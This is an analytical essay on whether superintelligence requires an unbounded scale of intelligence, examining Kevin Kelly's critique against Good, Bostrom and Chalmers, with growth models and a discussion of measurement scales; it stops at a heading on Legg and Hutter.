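# Whether intelligence can be increased without bound, and the argument that superintelligence is therefore impossible

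## The argument and the terms it uses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at nearly every kind of mental work. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether one could exist. Some of Bostrom's critics argue that superintelligence is a myth because it would require an intelligence that can grow forever, and nothing in nature grows forever. They often add that when a computer wins at chess or Go, we learn about the game but not about a general ability that engineers could keep increasing.

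Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a widely shared version of the first objection in his essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017.

### Kelly's essay

Kelly writes that audiences at his talks most often ask whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take our jobs and resources and drive us extinct. He grants that some very able people, including Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, take this seriously. He says their worry rests on five assumptions. He thinks no evidence supports any of them, and he offers a counter-claim to each.

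| The alleged assumption | The counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| We will make AIs into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media |
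| Intelligence can be expanded without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The fourth row matters most here. Kelly says that the idea of a superhuman intelligence, especially one that keeps improving itself, rests on an "essential belief that intelligence has an infinite scale". He finds no evidence for that belief and argues against it by analogy. He says that temperature is finite at both ends, and that space, time and speed are finite too. He accepts that the number line may be infinite, but says that every known physical attribute is finite, so reason presumably is as well.

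The list is open to dispute, since cosmologists have not settled whether space is finite. But even if every item is right, the analogy gives only some reason to expect that intelligence has a limit, and doesn't indicate where that limit is. Kelly recognizes this and immediately asks where it lies: "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He suggests that perhaps human beings are already at the maximum, or only a short way below it.

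He puts this as a question and gives no argument for placing the limit near the human level. Some of his own examples count against it, because they describe animals and machines that surpass humans on some dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. A pocket calculator is, in his words, "a genius in math", and a search engine can hold every word on six billion web pages.

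In the same part of the essay, Kelly separately disputes that AI is growing exponentially, by which he means doubling in power at some regular interval. In 2017 he could find no sign of such growth in what AI systems did, only in the resources that people spent on them. He had asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent forecaster of rapid progress, for evidence. Kurzweil answered that each further level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so developers add levels at a steady pace. Kelly took this as nearly the reverse of an explosion. Whether or not he was right, the rate at which an ability grows doesn't determine how high its limit is.

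### What Good and Bostrom defined

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the older of the two definitions used in the debate. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition compares a single machine with the cleverest single person, and the machine must be far better at every intellectual activity.

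Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that a machine that far surpasses everybody at all such activities can design better machines than any engineer can, and that those machines can design better ones in turn. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The explosion is a prediction he derives from his definition, not part of the definition, and he does not predict that it would go on forever.

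Good was also answering B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in August 1962 that nobody has any reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. (Kelly makes much the same point 55 years later, observing that we can make a human in nine months.) Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He does not explain how he arrived at the factor of two.

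Bostrom defines superintelligence more loosely in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good required superiority in all intellectual activities, but under Bostrom's definition a machine could do worse than people at a few things and still qualify. "Humans" is also vaguer than Good's "any man however clever", and on its own it could mean the average person.

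Bostrom's other wordings remove most of that doubt, because they compare superintelligence with the best individual humans. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required it to far surpass "the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and skill with people among those fields, as well as creative work in science. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a second wording from the 2014 book, which makes the comparison with "the best current human minds". In the 1998 paper, Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community from being superintelligences because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

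No machine can outperform people at tasks they already do perfectly, which is a small difficulty for defining superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance. *Superintelligent* (2016), a reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, therefore allows an alternative. In every cognitive domain, a superintelligence must either beat all humans by a significant margin or be optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. At tic-tac-toe, it only has to play optimally, and a careful human opponent will still draw.

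Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky define their terms by comparison with people. None of their definitions requires intelligence to have no upper limit.

### The argument in steps

The critics think that the requirement is there anyway, hidden in the idea. In numbered form their argument runs:

1. Superintelligence requires that intelligence can be increased without bound.
2. Intelligence cannot be increased without bound.
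3. So superintelligence is impossible.

"Without bound" here means without an upper limit, so for every level of intelligence there is a higher one that can be reached. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one of its two premises.

This reconstruction is somewhat tidier than what the critics wrote. Kelly gives a version of each premise but does not draw the conclusion. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis charges Bostrom with assuming that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity" with a single well-defined value. Davis adds in a footnote that the quantity is, more precisely, bounded only by the finite size of the universe and other such cosmological considerations, which gives it a limit, though a very distant one. His complaint is also narrower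 than premise 1. He thinks Bostrom's expectation of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence relies on treating intelligence as one-dimensional and potentially infinite, and that the expectation weakens without this idealisation.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives both objections in the Popular Science article *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). He calls it a fallacy to think of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", an elixir that can solve any problem. In his view, intelligence is a collection of gadgets, each containing knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain, and any real person or machine has to acquire that knowledge one domain at a time. He dismisses talk of an AI that will "exceed human-level intelligence" as nonsensical.

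Pinker's version of the companion argument concerns the systems of the 2010s, which could drive cars, caption photographs and beat people at Go. He credits their success to faster chips and more data, not to a better understanding of intelligence, and calls each system an "idiot savant". A captioning program described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program would fail after a slight change in the scoring rules. The general argument is that a program wins at Go by exploiting regularities of Go, so its victory is not evidence of a general capacity (an ability that produces success across many unlike tasks) and gives engineers nothing to scale up into a superintelligence.

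If this reasoning is sound, it removes one kind of evidence. Somebody could accept all of it and still expect superintelligence on other grounds.

The people the argument targets had also already accepted much of it. Wilks notes that Bostrom's definition has to specify many domains because computers have long outperformed us in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. In 1965 Good worried that a chess machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory", and he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game to make memorised openings useless. Bostrom imagines a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 and remarks that it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions, with less general intelligence than an ordinary adult.

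The two objections are in tension. The argument from limits treats intelligence as a quantity with an upper limit. The companion argument, like Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions, gives reason to doubt that such a quantity exists. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless, so is the claim that humans may already be the smartest possible. Kelly is aware of this problem. He sets aside "the recurring problem of a single dimension" to ask where the limit lies, then falls back on the position that each dimension has its own limit.

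### Four claims that the debate runs together

Bostrom's critics often write as if they faced a single thesis. There are at least four:

1. Intelligence is unbounded.
2. Levels of intelligence far above the human one exist.
3. Machines can reach those levels.
4. Machines would reach them fast.

Kelly's list of finite physical quantities bears directly only on the claim that intelligence is unbounded, which Bostrom does not appear to make. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a given volume with a given amount of energy can contain. He adds that a civilisation expanding no faster than light could increase its resources only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. Exponential growth eventually outgrows cubic growth, so, barring new physics, computing power cannot grow exponentially forever. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute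 (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Davis's review in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) and denied that Bostrom says intelligence can be infinite. MIRI pointed to a passage in the book where Bostrom gives an equation for runaway growth and then warns that its assumptions would fail as a system approached the physical limits of information processing.

Levels of intelligence far above ours can exist only if there is a lot of headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the upper limit. A limit can be finite and still be far away. Speed, Kelly's own example, is limited because nothing travels faster than light, but light is more than a million times faster than a nerve signal, as Bostrom observes in a note that MIRI quotes. When Kelly asks whether we might already be at the maximum, he is questioning whether there is any headroom.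 This is a more serious challenge to Bostrom than the one about infinity, because if humans were at or near the top in most domains, there could be no superintelligence, whether or not intelligence could be infinite.

A level of ability might also be possible in principle but out of reach for any machine that people can build. Kelly's point about the cost of imitating brains in silicon concerns this practical limit. Bostrom was fairly cautious in his short answer for the website Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He wrote that machines will "probably" be better at thinking than we are one day, and that there is little information about how far away that is.

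He listed speed as a separate item in the same answer. He thinks AI will probably take less time to go from human level to superintelligence than to go from its 2015 level to human level. In an earlier Edge contribution, from 2009, he had described a machine repeatedly designing smarter versions of itself as "one type of scenario" for that step, which leaves room for others. MIRI also separates the question of whether self-improvement would accelerate from the question of whether the result would take decades, months or hours.

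Even an intelligence explosion, the fast scenario, does not require an infinite scale of intelligence. According to Muehlhauser (2012), it requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". Kelly's objection about missing exponential growth and Davis's objection to Bostrom's equations both concern speed. If both are right, superintelligence may still come, but slowly or later than Bostrom expects.

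### What Kelly concludes

The computer scientist Edward Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, took the word "myth" in Kelly's subtitle to imply that superhuman AI will not occur. Felten himself thought it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Kelly invites that reading of "myth" by calling superhuman AI a religious idea and comparing those who await it to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose followers prayed for the wartime aeroplanes to return with more goods.

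But Kelly's stated conclusion is much weaker. He says that he could be wrong, and that we might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence and even that it is "infinite in all directions". He puts the probability of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", though he thinks it highly unlikely, and he calls superhuman AI a remote but possible existential threat that is worth considering. He agrees with those who worry about it that engineers should build friendly AIs with values that match ours. He compares the threat to an asteroid strike, which justifies some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else. Kelly has "no evidence so far" where the numbered argument has "cannot", and "unlikely" where it has "impossible". Showing that he is mistaken would therefore require evidence, and a gap in his logic would not be enough.

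Kelly instead expects a great variety of artificial minds, most of them unlike ours and none general-purpose. He thinks many will exceed us in some respects, and some will solve problems that we cannot. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defends a similar view, that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Kelly adds a stronger claim: "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares AI to two centuries of industrial machinery, which as a class beats any person at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

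That last claim is the one that conflicts with Good's definition, and it nearly conflicts with Bostrom's, depending on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. Kelly derives it from an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design at once, and that specialised devices will outperform a general-purpose one. The claim doesn't depend on temperature or anything else being finite. A mind could face that trade-off whether the scale of intelligence is finite or infinite.

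## Whether superintelligence requires unlimited intelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence involves only two levels, the human one and another far above it. The critics' first premise, that superintelligence requires intelligence to increase without bound, asks for much more. Written out in full, the two claims are:

- Superintelligence is possible: there is some level, far above the best human level, that a machine could reach.
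- Intelligence is unbounded: for every level, however high, there is a higher one that a machine could reach.

Superintelligence is possible if there is a level *y* that a machine could reach far above the best human level *h*, written ∃*y* (*y* ≫ *h*). Intelligence is unbounded if for every level *x* there is a higher level *y* that a machine could reach, written ∀*x* ∃*y* (*y* > *x*).

If intelligence is unbounded, superintelligence is possible, because machines could pass any level, including whichever one counts as far above ours. But superintelligence doesn't require unbounded intelligence, and one consistent counterexample is enough to show this. If the best human scored 1 and machines could reach any score up to 1,000 but none above it, intelligence would be bounded, yet superintelligence would still be possible because a machine could score 500.

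Felten, replying to Kelly on the Princeton CITP blog, argued that superintelligence need not be unlimited because it "only needs to outperform us". He thought superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote Kelly's sentence about an infinite scale and respond that "a truly infinite scale is not necessary". They say that a machine vastly more capable than people would be dangerous enough, and that limits to growth do not prevent one from emerging.

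That reply is enough to answer the premise. They also suggest, quoting another writer, that artificial general intelligence may escape some of the "hard physics constraints" on growth. This is doubtful, since computers are physical devices, but the reply does not depend on it.

Even people who share Kelly's doubts define superintelligence by comparison with humans. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel agrees with Kelly that the danger is overblown. He defines a superintelligence as something next to which humans would seem at least like children and at most like ants.

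Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take superintelligence seriously while believing that machine intelligence has an upper limit. Their Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They expect that such a system would not be omnipotent, and they place it on a continuum of machine intelligence with a theoretical endpoint, which they call Universal AI.

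### How high the limit would have to be

A limit could still rule out superintelligence if it were low enough. Suppose the best human ability is 1, and that a machine starting there would double its ability every year if nothing held it back. To see what different limits would do, we can use the logistic equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives as the standard example of growth that levels off:

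d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

Here *A* is the ability, *t* is time, *k* sets the early rate of growth and *K* is the limit. While *A* is much smaller than *K*, the subtracted term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms come to cancel each other and growth stops. Limits of 1.05, 3 and 1,000 give these results:

| Limit | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
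|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31 | 506 | 999 |
| None | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Intelligence is bounded in all of the first three rows, but only a limit of 1.05 clearly rules out superintelligence, because a machine 5% better than the best human does not greatly exceed human performance. A limit of 1,000 is more than high enough for superintelligence. With a limit of 3, the answer depends on how much difference a threefold advantage makes in practice.

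For the first five years, growth towards a limit of 1,000 is also almost the same as unlimited growth, reaching 31 instead of 32. Someone who knew only that the growth must eventually stop could not tell from those years how far it would go.

These numbers are only illustrative. They also depend on there being a scale on which "three times as intelligent" means something, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

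### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

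To build a speed superintelligence, engineers would need a machine that matches human thinking and hardware that runs it many times faster than a brain. The machine wouldn't need any thoughts that a person couldn't have. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through nearly three years of thinking in a day. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written in reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that a speed superintelligence avoids one of Hoel's objections. Hoel thinks humans may already have close to the best balance of mental abilities, but a machine could have the same balance and still be much faster.

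Faster thinking may not speed up all research equally. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that no AI could produce working nuclear fusion in a day by thinking about past experiments, because somebody has to run new ones. This is a reasonable point about laboratory sciences, where a fast mind would spend much of its time waiting for results, but it applies less to mathematics or programming.

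A collective superintelligence would need many minds and a good way of dividing work among them. It would have to far outperform the companies and scientific communities that Bostrom excluded from his definition of superintelligence in 1998. Getting enough minds may be the easier part. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms lasted another decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. They present this as a hypothetical extrapolation, and it doesn't show that the copies would work well together.

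A quality superintelligence would need ways of thinking much better than ours. It is the only one of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence that would be directly impossible if human reasoning were already as good as reasoning can get. Such a limit on how well a mind can think would not restrict how fast it can think or how many minds can work together.

Kelly seems to accept this. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the copy of his essay on his site The Technium, lists possible minds that would be "superior to us in some way". The list starts with a mind like a human one but faster, which he calls "the easiest AI mind to imagine", and includes a global supermind made of millions of dumb minds. He could fairly reply that being superior in some way is much less than being superior at virtually everything.

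### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for superintelligence in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

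1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

He gives a rough timetable in which AI arrives within centuries and each later step takes decades. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages of resources, or decisions not to build such machines.

He expects AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine that engineers should eventually be able to copy closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

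His step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to make a more intelligent system. Machine learning is an example, since researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but he says it is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve the process to have more intelligent children.

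The step from AI+ to AI++ follows Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. It depends on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers writes that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, so the process need not continue forever. Suppose AI++ requires a hundredfold increase on some measure. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, 49 generations are enough, and the argument would still work if the fiftieth could make no further improvement. If each generation doubles the measure, seven are enough.

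But a long series of improvements can fall short of superintelligence if the improvements shrink. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the machines improve forever but never get more than about 21% above their starting point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers's argument. *The Singularity: A Reply* answers that Chalmers's definitions already require each generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. This resolves the logical objection but leaves open whether machines could keep making gains of that size. Chalmers says his argument may depend largely on this question.

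He had discussed three ways in which it might fail, under the name "structural obstacles":

- Limits in intelligence space: humans are at or near the highest possible level.
- Failure of takeoff: higher levels exist, but we are not clever enough to build anything that reaches them.
- Diminishing returns: we can build machines smarter than ourselves, but the improvements shrink from there.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the three objections, but he finds the objection from limits implausible. He accepts that physics and computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human minds are close to those limits. He says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive at or near the maximum.

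This is an argument from plausibility, and he has not measured where the maximum is. The argument would be weaker if evolution had selected strongly for intelligence for so long that brains had stopped improving. Even then, brains could have stopped improving because of constraints particular to them, such as their need for energy and the width of the birth canal, which a machine would not share.

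Chalmers also considers whether we might be at a local maximum, where better minds exist but no series of small improvements leads to them. He thinks this is unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways that there are probably many routes to better ones. Designers can also jump to a promising but quite different design, which evolution cannot do.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed a different kind of limit. He argued that AI++ would have to belong to a more powerful class of computing systems than ordinary computers, and that ordinary computers could never create such a system. Chalmers replied that if human minds are ordinary computing systems, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it.

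The same reply applies to the limits that the physicist Matthew Fox describes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He argues that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. As far as anyone knows, people can't do these things either, so these limits don't show how much better than us a machine could be.

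Even if human methods of thinking were close to the best possible, Chalmers believes that gains in speed and numbers could produce something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. The gap between it and us might be as large as the gap between humans and dogs, if not humans and mice. This is an extreme case, since five years is about 158 million seconds, and Chalmers doesn't show that anyone could build such a being. But even a far slower one would be a serious problem for the view that a limit on the quality of thought rules out superintelligence.

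### Claims that do need an unbounded scale

Kelly's objection does apply to some views of superintelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attributes to AI researchers the idea that superintelligence means passing a point after which AI is capable of "unending self-improvement". Under that definition, the critics' first premise would be nearly true. Endless self-improvement does need an unbounded scale if every gain is at least some minimum size, but gains that shrink fast enough can continue forever below a fixed limit, as with the machines whose gains keep halving.

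The definition of superintelligence in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to beat teams of human experts by a statistically significant margin on every family of tasks tested. It also requires "sustained positive curvature of self-improvement", meaning that the system improves faster and faster.

If "sustained" meant forever, the definition would need an unbounded scale, because a curve that rises at an ever-increasing rate eventually passes every level. It doesn't need one for a test lasting months or years. The definition also requires near-saturation on measures of coordination and embodiment, which makes sense only if those measures have a maximum.

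The clearest case is a literal singularity. In mathematics, this is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Ord explains how one can arise from a common model of self-improving AI, in which the rate of growth depends on the current level of ability:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

If *r* is 1, the ability grows exponentially. If *r* is greater than 1, it passes every finite level before a definite date. For example, if *r* is 2, *k* is 1 per year and ability starts at 1, then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). Ability reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year. At the end of the year it has no finite value. An ability with an upper limit could follow this curve only until it reached that limit.

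Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes ability would really become infinite on a finite date. People who use models that predict this typically expect them to stop matching reality before that date, perhaps because ability reaches an upper limit. If that limit were many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the model could still describe most of the growth correctly. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. That kind of growth also needs an unbounded scale to continue forever.

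The word "singularity" probably causes some of the confusion, because people use it for very different claims. Chalmers describes a strict sense in which speed and intelligence both go to infinity. In his example, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. The first takes two years to produce its successor, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He adds that known physics rules this out.

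He defends a more moderate version, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, which doesn't require anything to go to infinity. A finite limit on intelligence would therefore refute only the strict version, in which intelligence becomes infinite. The moderate version faces other objections. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, disputes the growth it assumes.

### The premise the critics need

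To get from the existence of a limit to the impossibility of superintelligence, the critics have to say where the limit is. A repaired version of their argument would be:

1. Superintelligence requires levels of intelligence far above the best human level.
2. The upper limit of intelligence lies at or near the best human level.
3. So superintelligence is impossible.

The first premise is now true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the second. Kelly says that most people imagine the limit to be as far above us as we are above an ant, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" The second premise goes further and claims that we are, but his comparison with temperature and speed doesn't support that claim.

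To defend the repaired premise, critics would have to address speed and collective superintelligence as well as quality superintelligence. They could argue that a mind of human quality running a thousand times faster would not far surpass humans, or that nobody could build one, but a limit on the quality of reasoning wouldn't establish either claim.

In another way, their task is easier, because Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains. A limit near the human level in a large share of them would be enough to rule out superintelligence in his sense. Measurements of how far performance on particular tasks can exceed the human level therefore bear directly on the premise.

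Anyone who claims that superintelligence is impossible should give a reason to think the limit on intelligence is near the human level, while anyone who predicts superintelligence should give reasons to think that the limit is much higher and that people can build superintelligent machines. Chalmers divides the burden similarly. He asks opponents to say which obstacle would stop an intelligence explosion, and proponents to show that there isn't one.

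*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* criticises Kelly for offering no evidence of a limit near the human level. This criticism would be decisive if Kelly claimed that superintelligence was impossible. He claims only that it is unlikely, which requires less evidence, but still more than an unanswered question.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go too far in the opposite direction when they suggest asking doubters to prove that superintelligence could never arise. It is very hard to prove that a future technology is impossible, and the lack of such a proof doesn't make the technology likely.

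Nobody has proved that superintelligence is possible or that it is impossible. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument that AI++, his term for superintelligence, is possible. But he and McDermott, a wholehearted sceptic about the singularity, both think it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible. Chalmers would be surprised even if the two levels were close.

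This seems right, and it makes a limit at the human level unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a limit somewhat above us, partly because we would first have to decide what counts as "somewhat". Chalmers notes that even if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one.

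## How the answer depends on the way intelligence is measured

Chalmers's remark about rescaled measures applies to the critics' argument as well as his own. Their second premise, that intelligence has an upper limit, can be true on one scale and false on another, even if both scales rank every person and machine in the same order.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a related objection from Walsh, who thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. Believers in the singularity predict that intelligence will grow faster and faster, but it isn't clear how to measure it. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to people who say that intelligence must stop growing, since they also need a measure on which it stops.

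### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several types of measurement scale, including ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On the Mohs scale of hardness, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10 because diamond scratches corundum, but by other tests diamond is about four times as hard.

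On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

We can multiply the numbers on a ratio scale by a positive constant without losing information, as when we convert metres to feet. On an interval scale we can also add a constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale we can change the numbers in any way that keeps their order.

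If no intelligence score exceeds *M*, then multiplying every score by a positive number *a* and adding *b* still leaves an upper limit, *aM* + *b*. Other order-preserving rescalings can remove an upper limit or create one. So if the scores are only ordinal, whether they have an upper limit depends on which numbers somebody chose.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that people in the AI industry assume, without justification, that the steps on a scale of intelligence are equal. Its main example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals "the log of the resources used to train and run it". He also wrote about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", which means nothing unless one unit of intelligence is the same amount everywhere on the scale. The essay also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a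 preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and then extrapolated the trend. School grades have an order, but according to the essay they are probably not distances along a single dimension.

The complaint seems right, and it also affects claims about how fast intelligence grows. On Altman's definition, using base-10 logarithms, every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If he had measured intelligence by the resources themselves, every tenfold increase would multiply it by ten. Both definitions rank the models in the same order, but the same history would look like steady growth on one and exponential growth on the other. Kelly assumed that levels of ability are equal steps when he took Kurzweil's answer about them as nearly the reverse of an explosion.

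One way to get a ratio scale is to define intelligence by something that already has one, such as money. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated artificial general intelligence as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. But, as Notes from the Circus points out, a thing's economic value can change with demand even when the thing itself does not. A machine's measured intelligence would therefore fall if its customers switched to a cheaper supplier.

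### Success rates and odds

Suppose three systems attempt the same kind of task and succeed 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. We can also describe them by their odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate.

| Success rate | Odds of success | Tasks in a row with at least an even chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 6 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 68 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 692 |

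The success rate can never pass 100%, and its improvements shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9, while the odds have no upper limit and grow about tenfold each time. Both columns describe the same results from the same systems, and a higher success rate always means higher odds.

Changing the scale can also turn an unbounded measure into a bounded one. If we replace every length of *x* metres with *x*/(1 + *x*), then 1 metre becomes 0.5, 9 metres becomes 0.9 and 99 metres becomes 0.99, but no length, however great, reaches 1.

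Even in Kelly's example of speed, whether there is a limit depends on the scale. Physicists also describe motion by its rapidity, artanh(*v*/*c*), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the speed of light, the rapidity is 1.47, 2.65 and 3.80, and it grows without bound as the speed approaches *c*. Small differences in speed near the limit can also be large physical differences. A particle at 99.9% of the speed of light is only 11% faster than one at 90%, but it has more than sixteen times the kinetic energy.

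Rescaling cannot change whether a highest level exists. If a system plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, nothing can play it better, whatever numbers we use. If systems can get ever closer to a success rate of 100% but never reach it, there is always a better one. The formula for unbounded intelligence, ∀*x* ∃*y* (*y* > *x*), is then true even though no success rate passes 100%. The formula is therefore weaker than what most people mean by unlimited intelligence, which is closer to the odds of success, since these grow without limit as the success rate approaches 100%.

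Intelligence can also be measured by what a system can do. For somebody with a single question to answer, the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy hardly matters. But if a job has 692 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish the job about half the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about one time in a thousand. To decide whether a machine greatly exceeds human performance, we have to look at differences like this, because the distance to the top of a scale isn't enough to tell us.

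### What an IQ of 10,000 would mean

An IQ score is a ranking against other people, not a quantity that could rise forever. Test-makers give a test to a large sample of people and assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. The scores follow a bell curve, so someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of people.

On this definition, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. About one person in 10^94,592 would score that high, but only about 10^11 people have ever lived. The claim that no machine will ever have an IQ of 10,000 is therefore right, but only because there aren't enough humans to rank the machine against.

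The older way of calculating IQ doesn't give a score of 10,000 a clear meaning either. Psychologists used to divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiply by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average fifteen-year-old scored 150. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to perform like an average thousand-year-old, and there are no thousand-year-olds to compare the child with.

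A machine slightly better than the best human at an IQ test and a machine vastly better would both be off the scale. Both might also get full marks, because the test has only so many questions. The psychologist Edwin Boring, quoted in Notes from the Circus, admitted in 1923 that intelligence in this sense is "what the tests test".

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

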